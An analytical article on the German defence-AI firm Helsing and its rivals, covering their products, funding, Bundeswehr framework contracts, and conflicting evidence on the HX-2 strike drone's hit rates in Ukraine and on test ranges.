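# Helsing, German defence AI startups and the Bundeswehr's adoption of AI

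## What Helsing makes and why Germany began buying from startups

Helsing is a Munich company that writes artificial-intelligence software for weapons and, since 2024, builds its own strike drones, unmanned aircraft that carry a warhead into a target and explode. Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded it in March 2021. It supplies Ukraine's army with drones paid for by the German government and has contracts with the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. Other young German firms, above all Quantum Systems and Stark, compete for the same money. Much of the public information about whether these firms' technology works and how far Germany has adopted it comes from the companies themselves.

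### The Zeitenwende

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Chancellor Olaf Scholz told parliament that Europe had reached a *Zeitenwende*, a turning point. The word became the name for the change in German defence policy that followed. Scholz announced a special fund of €100 billion for the Bundeswehr. Parliament had to amend the constitution to create it, because Germany's "debt brake" limits the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35% of economic output. A second amendment, in March 2025, exempted defence spending above 1% of output from the limit. For 2026 the regular defence budget is about €82.7 billion and the special fund adds about €25.5 billion, a total of roughly €108 billion.

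The case for buying from startups came from the war in Ukraine, where large numbers of cheap drones began to destroy expensive equipment. Contrary Research, the research arm of an American investment firm, gives the example of the Abrams tank, which costs about $10 million. Russian troops destroyed five of the 31 the United States had sent, using drones that can cost as little as $500. The special fund alone does not explain the turn to startups, since its first large purchases included 35 F-35 fighters and 60 Chinook helicopters, both from long-established American manufacturers.

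German planners put that lesson into the Bundeswehr's first military strategy, which the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, presented in April 2026. Most of it is secret. The broadcaster Deutsche Welle reported in *Germany unveils first-ever military strategy for Bundeswehr* (2026) that the strategy names Russia as the greatest threat and sets a goal of 460,000 soldiers by the mid-2030s, including 200,000 reservists. In March 2026 the Bundeswehr had about 185,400 soldiers on active duty.

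The public version is the *Gesamtkonzeption militärische Verteidigung* (2026) by Germany's defence ministry, the Bundesministerium der Verteidigung. The ministry expects armies to produce simple systems ever faster and more cheaply, until quantity itself becomes an advantage. It worries that the Bundeswehr could use up its few high-technology weapons against an enemy's cheap ones, so it wants a mix of advanced systems, existing stock and cheap mass-produced technology. It also calls AI indispensable for handling the volume of data on a modern battlefield, and expects the enemy to use AI and autonomous systems without restriction.

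The strategy gave reasons for a course the Bundeswehr had already taken. By July 2025 it was testing strike drones from both Helsing and Stark ahead of a decision on regular purchases.

### A software company that began building drones

None of Helsing's founders came from an arms manufacturer. Reil, a biologist, left his doctorate at Oxford in 2001 to start NaturalMotion, which made animation software for games and films. He sold it to the games company Zynga in 2014 for $527 million. Scherf was a partner at the consultancy McKinsey and spent two years as a special adviser in the German defence ministry, where he organised the creation of the Bundeswehr's information service. Köhler is a machine-learning engineer who worked on medical AI at a Munich research centre. He has said the methods for detecting drones are not so different from those for finding cancer in CT scans.

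Reil traces the idea to 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea and, in his view, European governments barely reacted. Another prompt was a 2018 protest by Google employees against a Pentagon contract. Contrary Research quotes him asking who would do such work if the best engineers refused.

This led to the company's pledge to sell only to democracies. Helsing at first relied on the *Economist*'s Democracy Index, a yearly ranking of countries, but the index did not settle borderline cases or how a country conducts itself in war. Helsing now holds ethics workshops in which all staff can contribute, and its three founders make the final decision using their own judgment rather than a fixed test.

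Helsing originally planned to put its software into other companies' weapons. It agreed partnerships with Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms manufacturer, in 2022 and with the Swedish firm Saab in 2023. It worked in a similar way in Ukraine on its first strike drone, the HF-1, a simple model with a plywood fuselage. The Ukrainian partner was responsible for the hardware and Helsing for the software, according to Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, a report from a Helsing press day in July 2025.

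Helsing moved into making its own hardware in December 2024 with the HX-2 drone. In the launch announcement, Helsing (2024), Scherf said that NATO urgently needed "precision mass", meaning accurate weapons in large numbers, on its eastern flank. He added that electronic warfare was taking away operators' ability to act by jamming or deceiving the radio links and satellite navigation on which drones depend. There was also an engineering reason, since the HX-2's X-shaped wings allow tighter manoeuvres than the HF-1's wings. Helsing may also have had a commercial motive, because a pure software firm needs manufacturers to install its product and its partnership with Rheinmetall had fallen through that same year.

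Helsing presents the HX-2 as Europe's answer to the Lancet, which Scherf calls the first mass-produced strike drone and which Russia has used thousands of times in Ukraine. Mass production is therefore central to Helsing's sales case. The company advertised a capacity of more than 1,000 HX-2s a month at its first factory, in southern Germany. At the press day, however, its sales chief, Simon Brünjes, said the plant could make 450 a month and would need more staff and training to reach 1,000. In 2025 Helsing agreed to buy the aircraft maker Grob, which gave it a place to build products much larger than the HX-2.

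### The product range

Most of the range still consists of software, and the descriptions that follow are largely the maker's own.

Altra links Helsing's other programs on land. It merges live data from reconnaissance drones, human spotters and other sources into one picture of the targets, which it shows on ground stations and handheld devices. It then suggests which weapon should engage which target, and it can correct artillery fire automatically. Helsing calls this a tenfold "force multiplier" on its product page, *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform*, without saying what it measured or against what. Barone (2026) gives a more sober account in *Helsing's HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac*, describing the operator as one node in a larger system that recognises targets and recommends engagements.

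Cirra analyses radar signals. A fighter's warning system traditionally compares each incoming radar signal with a library of known signatures, but newer air-defence radars run on software and can change their signals, so the library may hold no match. Helsing's *Cirra* describes a neural network that learns the general structure of radar signals and can therefore classify an unfamiliar one and estimate what its operator intends. The customer is the German air force, which wants to equip 15 Eurofighter jets for electronic warfare. Helsing (2025) announced in November 2025 that the concept phase was complete and that the integration, which is to take three years, was still to come, so Contrary Research is premature in writing that the air force has already integrated the software into the Eurofighter. Until then, Cirra had flown in a test aircraft, on flights Helsing carried out itself.

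Centaur is an AI fighter pilot. Helsing trains it by reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats a task in simulation and keeps the behaviour that scores best. The project became public in June 2024, when Helsing (2024) said it was intended for both existing jets and future uncrewed aircraft. Helsing claims "human-level performance in air combat" on its product page, *Autonomous air dominance*. Flight trials in a Saab Gripen followed in 2025.

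Centaur is also meant to fly the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft of about four tonnes that Grob is developing. Helsing (2026) plans a first flight in early 2027, service from 2029 and a radar-jamming version in 2031. But according to Großwald's *Hensoldt Delivers the First Three CAIRAS Missile-Warning Sets for Helsing's CA-1 Europa* (2026), the customer, the defence ministry, surveyed the market for such aircraft and concluded that every available system needed further development and that its planned procurement route could not deliver one by 2029.

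The SG-1 Fathom is an underwater glider about two metres long that patrols for up to three months, listening for ships and submarines. Helsing's newest product is CONTRA, an air defence system it unveiled on 26 October 2026. *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System* (Safronov, 2026) describes how it combines data from many sensors into one air picture and assigns interceptors to incoming drones and missiles under human oversight. Helsing has signed a first contract for CONTRA, but its two new interceptor missiles are still in testing. Their selling point is a price of under $100,000 a shot, according to *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia's fast-flying Geran drones* (Sprenger, 2026).

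### How an HX-2 mission works

The HX-2 has four electric propellers, weighs 12 kilograms, carries a warhead of up to 4 kilograms and has a stated range of 100 kilometres. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* relays a press briefing in which Köhler gave the fullest public account of a mission. In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian crew near Pokrovsk, in the Donetsk region, described the same mission sequence to a reporter from a user's perspective.

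An HX-2 mission begins when a reconnaissance drone or another source finds a target. The crew sends the HX-2 the target's coordinates and a short description, such as a battle tank in a fixed position. Two soldiers attach the wings and set the HX-2 on a catapult. A pilot and a navigator sit at laptops in a shelter, and the pilot gives the command to launch.

Most drones find their position using GPS or a similar satellite system, but those signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and a modest transmitter can drown them out. The HX-2 uses a downward-facing camera instead. Its software works out the drone's position by matching hundreds of terrain features to a digital map stored on board. Helsing says this works in daylight and in limited visibility. The camera still needs a clear view of the ground, though, and the crew near Pokrovsk broke off the flight that DW watched when the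 sky clouded over and the pilot had trouble navigating.

In the target area, the software searches the camera image for an object that fits the description, then proposes a target to the pilot. Helsing says the software considers the context as well as the shape. The crew's commander, who is from outside the company and goes by the call sign Black, confirmed that the HX-2 can identify targets independently. Black added that the software cannot tell whether a target has already been destroyed, a limitation the sales material does not mention.

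The pilot then decides whether to confirm the target. If the pilot confirms it, the drone switches to terminal guidance, in which software keeps the target in view and steers towards it without the pilot's help. Köhler calls the last three seconds decisive. The drone is diving at high speed, the wind near the ground differs from the wind at 300 metres, and the target may be moving. The software has to adjust for all of this within milliseconds, and it cannot recover from a mistake at that stage.

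Helsing trains this "software pilot" mostly in simulation. Köhler estimates that calibrating such a system takes 3,000 to 4,000 flights in all kinds of conditions. The company says it wrecked about thirty drones a week for two years, which comes to roughly 3,100. Calibrating each new version with real flights alone would take about another two years, so Helsing uses real flights mainly to make the simulation more accurate.

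Terminal guidance is attractive because of jamming. The pilot of an ordinary attack drone steers by the camera picture and needs the radio link until the moment of impact. The link tends to fail close to the target, where the drone drops low, hills and buildings block the signal, and vehicles often carry jammers. With terminal guidance, the drone steers itself over this last stretch and no longer needs the link. Both armies in Ukraine also avoid jamming by flying drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable instead of using radio, though the cable limits how far and how freely they can fly.

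Helsing claims much more than this in its advertising. In its launch announcement, it promised "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance", and the defence publisher Janes quoted company material that called the HX-2 "immune". Black told DW that the HX-2, like most drones, is vulnerable to electronic warfare. Helsing told the broadcaster that it was still adapting the drone to front-line conditions, in particular to Russia's constantly changing jamming methods, which is hard to reconcile with "immune". The company's claim that one operator can control a whole swarm of HX-2s has also not been independently confirmed so far.

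It is less clear what happens if jamming cuts the link before the pilot has confirmed a target. Janes, citing the company, reported that a drone that has lost contact could still search for, identify and engage targets. Calibre Defence reported that Helsing could technically leave the decision to the software but reserves it for a person on ethical grounds. If both accounts are right, Helsing chooses to require confirmation, and the drone could engage targets without it.

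### The other firms

Quantum Systems, also from the Munich area, is older than Helsing and became known for reconnaissance drones, which find targets but do not strike them. It has since moved into air defence. In June 2026, Airbus and Quantum Systems agreed to explore mounting Quantum Systems' drone interceptors on military helicopters, beginning with the H145M (Airbus, 2026).

Stark, a Berlin company, is Helsing's most direct competitor. Its strike drone Virtus, also called OWE-V, takes off vertically, so it needs no catapult. Florian Seibel, a co-founder of Quantum Systems, helped start Stark in 2024.

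Rheinmetall, a Düsseldorf group that makes tanks, artillery and ammunition, is the established rival. After its partnership with Helsing ended, it turned to Auterion, which competes with Helsing in drone software, and it now offers its own strike drone. ARX Robotics, which builds unmanned ground vehicles, is closer to a partner. Since September 2025 it has worked with Helsing on linking such vehicles with drones for reconnaissance and attack.

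## What the contracts and the money show

Private investors have put more money into Helsing than into any other European defence startup. The German state's commitments are harder to add up because headline figures combine drones the Bundeswehr has ordered with drones it may order later.

### Helsing's investors

Helsing's first large backer was Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify. His investment company, Prima Materia, put in about €100 million in November 2021, when Helsing was eight months old. General Catalyst, an American venture capital firm, led the next two rounds, €209 million in 2023 and €450 million in 2024. Helsing's Swedish partner Saab joined the 2024 round, according to defence-industry.eu's *Helsing further strengthens European defence capabilities with funding round*. Prima Materia led again in June 2025, in a €600 million round that valued Helsing at €12 billion.

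That round led several bands, including Deerhoof and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard, to take their music off Spotify in the summer of 2025 in protest against Ek. They did not want their work to help finance weapons. Massive Attack followed in September. Ek was still co-chairman of Helsing, alongside the former Airbus chief Tom Enders, when Helsing (2026) announced its next round.

Helsing closed this round in July 2026, raising $1.8 billion at a valuation of $18 billion, nearly 30% higher in dollars than a year before. Press reports in May had put the round at $1.2 billion. Dina (2026), in *Helsing raises $1.8bn at an $18bn valuation*, points out that the valuation did not rise with the extra money, so the investors who wanted more shares did not bid up the price.

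Much of the new money is American. Eight of the ten investors Helsing named are from the United States, including Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Lightspeed Venture Partners, which co-led the round. This is slightly awkward for a company that offers European governments independence from foreign technology. Helsing says it "remains predominantly European-owned", which is plausible. Investors paid $1.8 billion for roughly a tenth of a company valued at $18 billion, too small a share to turn a comfortable European majority into a minority. An unnamed source quoted in Entrepreneur Loop's *Europe's Defense AI Giant Helsing Funding Nears $1.2B at $18B Valuation* (2026) put European ownership at roughly 80% shortly before the round closed, but nobody has confirmed the figure.

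A valuation is the price of a share in the latest funding round multiplied by the number of shares. Helsing's valuation mostly reflects contracts that investors expect it to win, since its known orders are far smaller. The Bundeswehr's first order for HX-2s, worth €269 million, equals less than 2% of the valuation.

### How the Bundeswehr bought strike drones

The Bundeswehr began with two trial contracts in April 2025, one with Helsing and one with Stark, for what it called "a large number" of strike drones. Under the plan described in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms* (Fiorenza, 2025), combat troops would receive drones early, work them into their tactics and report back. The military leadership would then decide whether to buy more, bring in other suppliers or choose a different system.

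Helsing hoped for a very large order. Its sales chief, Simon Brünjes, estimated in July 2025 that the Bundeswehr needed 120,000 HX-2s, enough to last the 60 days it would take to raise production after a war broke out. He raised the figure to 200,000 to allow for enemy strikes on the depots. The order that followed was a small fraction of that.

Any German defence purchase above €25 million needs approval from the budget committee of the Bundestag, the federal parliament. In February 2026 the government sent the committee two seven-year framework contracts, one for Helsing and one for Stark. These set the terms on which the Bundeswehr can order, without obliging it to order the full quantity. *Germany awards Stark and Helsing contracts to deliver next-generation strike drones* (Page, 2026) reports the figures from documents obtained by the *Financial Times*. Each company would get a first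 order of €269 million. Options to order more under the same contracts could raise Helsing's total to €1.46 billion and Stark's to €2.86 billion. The contracts also contain "innovation clauses", which require both firms to keep supplying upgraded versions.

Page writes that the reason for Stark's much higher maximum is unknown. The number of drones is blacked out in the documents, but Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives 4,300 HX-2s and 2,200 Virtus for the first orders. If those numbers are right, an HX-2 costs about €63,000 and a Virtus about €122,000, including any accompanying equipment and services. At these prices, either maximum would buy a little over 23,000 drones. The most likely explanation is therefore that the ministry wanted the option to buy equal numbers of each, and the Virtus costs about twice as much.

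The committee approved both contracts on 25 February 2026 but attached a binding resolution. DroneXL (2026), citing Reuters, quotes the lawmakers' concern about "billions in de facto budget commitments over a long period". The newspaper junge Welt gives the speed of technical change as another reason for caution, since new defences or tactics can make a drone obsolete within months. The committee therefore capped the purchases and ordered the ministry to report on progress. Defense News (2026) reports that cancellation clauses let the government withdraw if a drone fails its qualification, the official tests a weapon must pass before the Bundeswehr may buy it in quantity.

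Reports differ on the cap. Defense News wrote that options could add €1 billion to each deal, for a total of about €1.27 billion per company. Security.Table's *Bundestag's Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026) puts the limit at €1 billion for each contract as a whole. The public official papers do not settle the matter, because the meeting agenda, the Bundestag's *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), lists both framework contracts without sums, and the government restricted access to one of the two submissions. The lower figure is more likely to be right, because Reuters gave a combined threshold of €2 billion for the two companies, which fits only if the first orders count towards it.

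It is also unclear which further orders the ministry must take to the committee for approval. Großwald reports that it must do so for all of them, while Security.Table reports that it must do so only for those above €1 billion. Either way, the original maximums can still be reached if parliament agrees, so DroneXL overstates the change when it writes that they "are now gone".

DroneXL reports that Rheinmetall missed the first purchase because it had no working demonstrator ready for the Bundeswehr's tests. The committee approved a third framework contract, for Rheinmetall's FV-014 strike drone, on 15 April 2026, and the company signed it a week later. Fiorenza (2026), in *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall*, puts the first order at €300 million, with an option for tens of thousands more drones.

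| Company and drone | Committee approval | First order | Reported maximum in the contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helsing HX-2 | 25 February 2026 | €269 million | €1.46 billion |
| Stark Virtus | 25 February 2026 | €269 million | €2.86 billion |
| Rheinmetall FV-014 | 15 April 2026 | about €300 million | almost €2.4 billion |

### Why most of the drones are not yet on order

Even the sums in the "first order" column are mostly conditional. By 19 November 2026 the Bundeswehr had placed firm orders only for the drones it needed for qualification. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026), citing the trade publication hartpunkt, attributes this to the Bundestag's condition that the Bundeswehr may buy drones from regular production only once the model has qualified.

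The money therefore falls into three categories. The Bundeswehr has firmly ordered the test drones. The committee has approved several thousand more from each company, which the ministry can order after qualification. Any further purchases are optional. News stories that credit Helsing or Stark with a contract worth billions include those options in the total.

The Bundeswehr normally finishes testing a weapon before soldiers train with it. To save time, it is doing both at once with the strike drones, which raises the risk of paying for something that does not work. Making the main order conditional on qualification limits that risk but gives up some of the time saved.

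STARK (2026) announced that it would begin deliveries in 2026 and deliver several thousand drones within two years of successful qualification. Großwald expects the first regular deliveries in early 2027, so any drones arriving in 2026 are probably for testing. Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026) records that the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, visited Helsing in Munich in early November and said qualification was "a few weeks" away. Later that month, hartpunkt's *Bundeswehr schließt Hot-Strike-Testkampagne mit Loitering Munition Virtus und HX-2 erfolgreich ab* (2026) reported that both drones had completed the live-warhead phase, but this was only one part of qualification.

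The first drones are due to go to the German armoured brigade in Lithuania in 2027. According to DroneXL, the army plans one strike drone battery, a unit of 60 to 150 soldiers, by 2027 and five more by 2029.

The purchase is still small by the standards of German rearmament. The three first orders total about €840 million, less than 1% of the roughly €108 billion available for defence in 2026. In July the same committee approved €6.3 billion for four frigates.

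### The dispute over Peter Thiel

The most public argument before the February vote was about Peter Thiel, a Stark shareholder. Thiel, an American investor who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, is a prominent supporter of President Donald Trump. Jeanne Dillschneider, a Green member of parliament, said that Thiel "openly rejects our democracy" and that the government could not explain how much influence he had at Stark. Her colleague Sebastian Schäfer asked for full disclosure of Stark's ownership and suggested that the company replace Thiel with another investor.

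Pistorius replied that Thiel held a single-digit percentage of Stark's shares and had no access to its operations. Stark said the stake was under 10% and carried no special voting rights, and it gave the government a written commitment. Pistorius and Andreas Schwarz, who handles the defence budget for the Social Democrats, told Defense News that this satisfied them.

A small stake without special rights makes it hard for Thiel to direct Stark. The reply does not address what happens if his holding grows or if Stark comes to depend on him for its next funding round. The Greens did not block the purchase. Großwald interprets the committee's conditions as partly a response to the dispute, but according to Reuters the lawmakers' proposal did not mention Thiel, and the same conditions applied to Helsing, where his influence was not at issue.

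### The combat cloud

Helsing's biggest German contract may turn out to be for software. France and Germany had planned a joint fighter aircraft as the centre of a programme called the Future Combat Air System. The plan collapsed in June 2026 after a long quarrel between Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault over who would lead. Germany decided to continue alone with one component of the programme, the "combat cloud", software that lets aircraft, drones, satellites and sensors share what they detect. The German version is called the Combat Fighter System Nucleus (CFSN).

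Despite its headline, *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reports only that the government was preparing to award Helsing the contract, citing documents seen by *Politico*. At €580 million, the contract would be worth more than twice the first HX-2 order. It would also give Helsing a more central role than it has with Cirra, its radar software, which is one part of a Eurofighter upgrade.

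It is still unclear whether Germany has signed the €580 million contract. On 4 November 2026 Helsing gave the source code of MissionOSBw to the BAAINBw, the Bundeswehr's procurement office. hartpunkt's *Combat Fighter System of Systems Nucleus* (2026) describes this program as the core of the CFSN purchase. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) calls it the first release, so more versions should follow. Companies rarely give governments source code without some agreement in force, but this one could be a smaller, preliminary agreement.

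The procurement office stressed in its announcement of the handover, *Softwarekern in staatlicher Hand* (2026), that a key part of future air combat systems was now in state hands. With the source code, the office can examine the software and could in principle ask another company to develop it. Bundeswehr buyers often depend on the original manufacturer for every change, which would be expensive with AI software that changes every few months.

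### Orders for Ukraine

Helsing's largest known orders by number of drones were for Ukraine, and Germany paid for them. The first, in 2024, was for 4,000 HF-1s, and Helsing announced the second, for 6,000 HX-2s, in February 2025. Together they total more than twice the 4,300 HX-2s reported for the Bundeswehr's first purchase. Helsing received both orders before the Bundeswehr had finished its testing.

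Ukraine's second order for Helsing drones is weaker evidence that they work than an army's repeat order after combat use usually is. Ukraine did not have to give up artillery shells or cheaper drones to pay for them, because the money came from another government, which also wanted to build up its own drone industry. The second order was for a new model, the HX-2, which Helsing had unveiled only two months earlier, so it could not reflect long experience with that model. Bloomberg later reported that Ukraine had held off ordering more HX-2s after problems at the front, which Helsing disputes.

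### Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems was slower to enter defence. Florian Seibel, a former Bundeswehr helicopter pilot, founded it with several partners in 2015, and its early drones surveyed land for civilian customers. Its best-known military product is the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically and then flies like an aeroplane. Onboard software helps recognise and follow vehicles or people in the camera image, and can help the drone navigate when jamming blocks satellite signals. A human crew decides how to use the information.

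Ukraine has used Quantum Systems' Vector drone since 2022, and Germany has paid for hundreds of them. The Bundeswehr also buys the Vector, under the name Falke. Quantum Systems opened a factory in Ukraine, which helps it change the design faster when soldiers at the front report problems. Its joint venture with the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics, agreed in December 2025, builds Ukrainian-designed drones in Germany for Ukraine's army and has a planned capacity of 10,000 a year.

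Quantum Systems drew investors' attention later than Helsing, but its valuation has since risen faster. It raised €160 million in May 2025, in a round led by the London firm Balderton Capital that valued it at more than €1 billion, and another €180 million that November at more than €3 billion. In July 2026 it raised $1.2 billion at a valuation of about $8 billion, more than double the previous one, according to Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion*.

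Seibel's part in founding Stark connects it to Quantum Systems, and Thiel has invested in both. Making strike drones in a separate firm kept weapons out of Quantum Systems' business when many European investors would not finance them. The separation is less clear now that Quantum Systems makes interceptors that destroy other drones.

### Equal money for different results

Helsing and Stark received orders of the same value in February. According to press reports, Helsing's HX-2 had done well in trials the previous autumn, while Stark's Virtus had missed its targets. The equal sums suggest that the ministry did not base them on trial results, so the size of these contracts is weak evidence of how well the technology works.

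Schwarz gave Defense News a different reason for the equal sums: "We want to treat everybody equally." With three suppliers, the Bundeswehr could test the drones against each other and then move money to the best one. This is a sensible way to buy an unfinished technology, but it means the first orders fund a competition that no supplier has won yet.

They are much better evidence of a change in politics. Members of parliament from Schwarz's party had been wary of arming any Bundeswehr drone, but in 2026 he defended buying thousands of armed drones.

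## What tests and combat use show

Published hit rates for Helsing's HX-2 drone run from about 36% to 100%. The low figure comes from a Ukrainian document on flights at the front, and the high one comes from Helsing's own accounts of trials on military ranges. Some of the gap probably reflects a real difference in performance, since targets are easier to hit on a range than at the front and Helsing has kept changing the drone. Some may come from differences in counting, since most of the figures were published without an explanation of what counted as an attempt.

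### The HF-1

The first complaints were about the HF-1, Helsing's first strike drone. Bloomberg reported criticism of its price and software in April 2025. Kyiv Post later summed up the criticism in Ukraine as "too expensive and ineffective".

Helsing had delivered 1,950 of the 4,000 drones on order by July 2025. In November, about 40% of the delivered HF-1s were still in Ukraine's stocks, according to a German defence ministry presentation that Bloomberg saw. That would be roughly 780 drones if none were delivered after July. Armies keep reserves, but a large unused stock of a cheap weapon during a war suggests that units preferred something else.

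The parties were by then converting the rest of the contract to the HX-2. Helsing responded that the contract had always provided for HF-1s first and HX-2s later. This is a little hard to reconcile with what its sales chief, Brünjes, told reporters in July. In Odessa Journal's *Helsing boosts Ukraine's defense with delivery of 1,950 AI loitering munitions*, he gives the number of HF-1s delivered and says another 2,050 are to come, though he may have been including HX-2s in the second number.

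Oleksandr Karpyuk, the senior sergeant of the unit that DW visited near Pokrovsk, gave the most favourable account of the HF-1. He said it also did badly at first, but that Helsing responded to the soldiers' feedback and the improved drone had hit more than 50% of its targets in that part of the front. He did not tell DW how many flights there had been.

### The HX-2's first months at the front

In July 2025 Brünjes expected the HX-2 to complete its qualification for Ukraine within weeks, according to Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict*. The German presentation, dated 20 November 2025, was much less encouraging. A unit under General Gunter Schneider, the new head of the ministry's armed forces department, compiled it. Bloomberg published the contents in January 2026 and also spoke to five people in Germany and Ukraine who knew how the drones had performed.

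According to the presentation, only 25% of the HX-2s launched in front-line tests by Ukraine's 14th Regiment, a drone unit. Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical problems with the catapult. Kutielieva and Balachuk report in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* that three of these sources also said jamming near the front cut the link between drone and operator.

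The presentation also listed three AI functions that both Helsing models should have had: terminal guidance, mid-flight navigation, and visual target acquisition. Kyiv Post's wording suggests that the drones had none of them, while UAS Vision's *Ukraine Holds Off New Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Setbacks* reports only that some were missing. Kutielieva and Balachuk also write of "some" components, so the drones probably lacked only some of the functions.

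If even terminal guidance was missing, these tests provide very little evidence about whether Helsing's AI works. A catapult fault is mechanical, and a drone without terminal guidance is as exposed to jamming in its last seconds as any other radio-controlled drone. The tests would be evidence that Helsing was delivering drones to the front before it had finished the features it advertised.

Helsing said it did not know of the presentation and denied that many HX-2s failed at take-off. It called the officially documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging" but did not publish it. A ministry spokeswoman said the leadership had neither reviewed nor approved the presentation, but she did not dispute its numbers. Ukraine declined to comment on classified information.

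The report did not slow the German purchase. According to Table.Media's *Helsing drones* (2026), the ministry was continuing with its plans by 21 January, two days after Bloomberg's story, and the members of parliament who handle defence saw no risk to them. The budget committee approved the contract a month later.

### Five hits in fourteen

The newspaper Die Welt then reported on a second document, which Ukraine had sent to the German defence ministry. It recorded five hits in 14 cases. *WELT*, a summary by the Ukrainian military news site Militarnyi, attributes most of the failures to the drone itself rather than to Russian air defences. The video link was unstable, the drone had trouble acquiring targets, and stiff touch controls forced operators into risky manoeuvres.

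Five hits in 14 attempts is 36%, but 14 attempts are too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples, runs from about 16% to 61%. Roughly, the result is compatible with any true hit rate in that range. The calculation assumes that every flight had the same chance of success, which is doubtful because the drone was changing from month to month. The document is good evidence that these HX-2s had a hit rate well below 100% at the front, but it doesn't show whether they usually missed or hit slightly more often than not.

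It is unclear from the published summaries whether the 14 drones include failed launches. If all 14 had already taken off, the 36% hit rate can be multiplied by the 25% of drones that managed to launch, which gives 9%, or about one hit for every eleven drones that a crew puts on the catapult. If the 14 include failed launches, 36% is already the rate for all attempts, and multiplying would count the launch failures twice. In that case the two documents must also describe different sets of drones, because five hits in 14 require at least 36% of the drones to have launched, not 25%.

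The crew near Pokrovsk is a small example of how much the counting matters. When DW's reporter watched them in March 2026, the HX-2's motor failed to start on the first attempt because of a problem connecting to the ground station, which Karpyuk said happens occasionally. The motor started on the second attempt, but this was the flight the crew broke off because of cloud. On their next deployment, without the reporter, they hit a truck, and they later showed DW a reconnaissance drone's video of the strike.

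If the drone on the second deployment launched at the first try, the crew had one hit from one completed attack, two flights or three launch attempts. The hit rate was therefore 100%, 50% or 33%, and each figure is defensible. A commander deciding whether to send the drone against a particular truck needs the 100% figure, while someone deciding how many drones to buy needs the 33% figure.

### Later reports, and the question of new orders

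Soldiers of Ukraine's 59th Brigade gave a much better figure in a video by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet. They said about 80% of the HX-2s they launched hit their targets, according to draftidf.co.il's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine*. The soldiers blamed the other 20% on faulty catapult launches and severe signal loss, so their count seems to include at least some failed launches, which makes 80% more impressive. But the account gives no date or number of flights, and Ukraine's government has good reason to praise a weapon that Germany pays for.

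The soldiers also mentioned occasional manufacturing defects in propellers and launchers, and asked for a larger warhead. One of their successes was hitting a Russian rocket launcher parked far behind its firing position, out of reach of ordinary drones.

Bloomberg and Helsing disagree about whether Ukraine stopped ordering HX-2 drones. Bloomberg reported that Ukraine was holding off on new orders and that Germany would not place another until Ukraine showed interest. Chomsky's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* quotes Helsing's statement that more than six Ukrainian units had asked for the drone and that the unit that tested it wanted over 1,000 more. Helsing also said it was delivering several hundred a month.

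Both accounts could be true. A unit can request drones without the government ordering more, and the monthly deliveries may all be part of the order for 6,000 HX-2s announced in February 2025. At 300 a month, that order would take 20 months to complete, so Ukraine could keep receiving new drones every month for a long time without ordering more.

More recent reports suggest that use has grown. In October 2026 a defence industry source told Janes that Ukrainian forces had flown thousands of HX-2 missions in a year and that demand was rising (Rozouvan, 2026, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*). The source called Ukrainian soldiers "our end-users", so probably works for Helsing or one of its partners. The Ukrainian publication Defense Express warned that such claims are difficult to check independently (24 Канал, 2026, *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый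 ход*).

"Thousands of missions" also seems inconsistent with Helsing's statement to DW, for a July 2026 article, that the HX-2 had not yet flown at the front in large enough numbers for a fundamental assessment. Flights may have increased sharply over the summer, or Helsing may have preferred not to discuss a hit rate, since it did not answer when DW asked for one in late April.

Part of the reported demand for the HX-2 has little to do with AI. The drone uses its own radio link, so it avoids two problems with Starlink, the satellite internet service that some other drones depend on. Russia jams Starlink around the city of Donetsk, and SpaceX, which runs the service, has limited moving terminals to about 160 kilometres an hour, well below the HX-2's top speed of 220.

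Neither the source's remarks nor Helsing's statement is evidence of a new government order. The scale is also modest for this war. 24 Канал reports that Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets, an American strike drone, in the summer of 2026 alone.

### Trials on military ranges

Helsing says the HX-2 achieved hit rates at or very close to 100% in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. A trial in May 2026 at Pabradė, Lithuania, during the US Army's Project Flytrap exercise on defending against drones, is better documented. American soldiers used 17 HX-2s and recorded 15 hits and two near misses, according to Litnarovych's *Ukraine-Proven Helsing HX-2 Drone Gets US Army Trial Run in Lithuania*, which cites the news site Axios. Militarnyi's *U.S. Army Tests German HX-2 Drones Already Used by Ukraine* attributes the count to the US military.

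Fifteen out of 17 is 88%, with a 95% interval from about 66% to 97%. This whole interval is above the one for the 14 Ukrainian cases, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. At least two other factors could help explain it. The drones in Lithuania were probably a later version, and conditions there were easier because Helsing had sent hardware and software engineers to the exercise and the crews did not have to watch for Russian drones hunting them. The published figures are not enough to work out how much each factor contributed.

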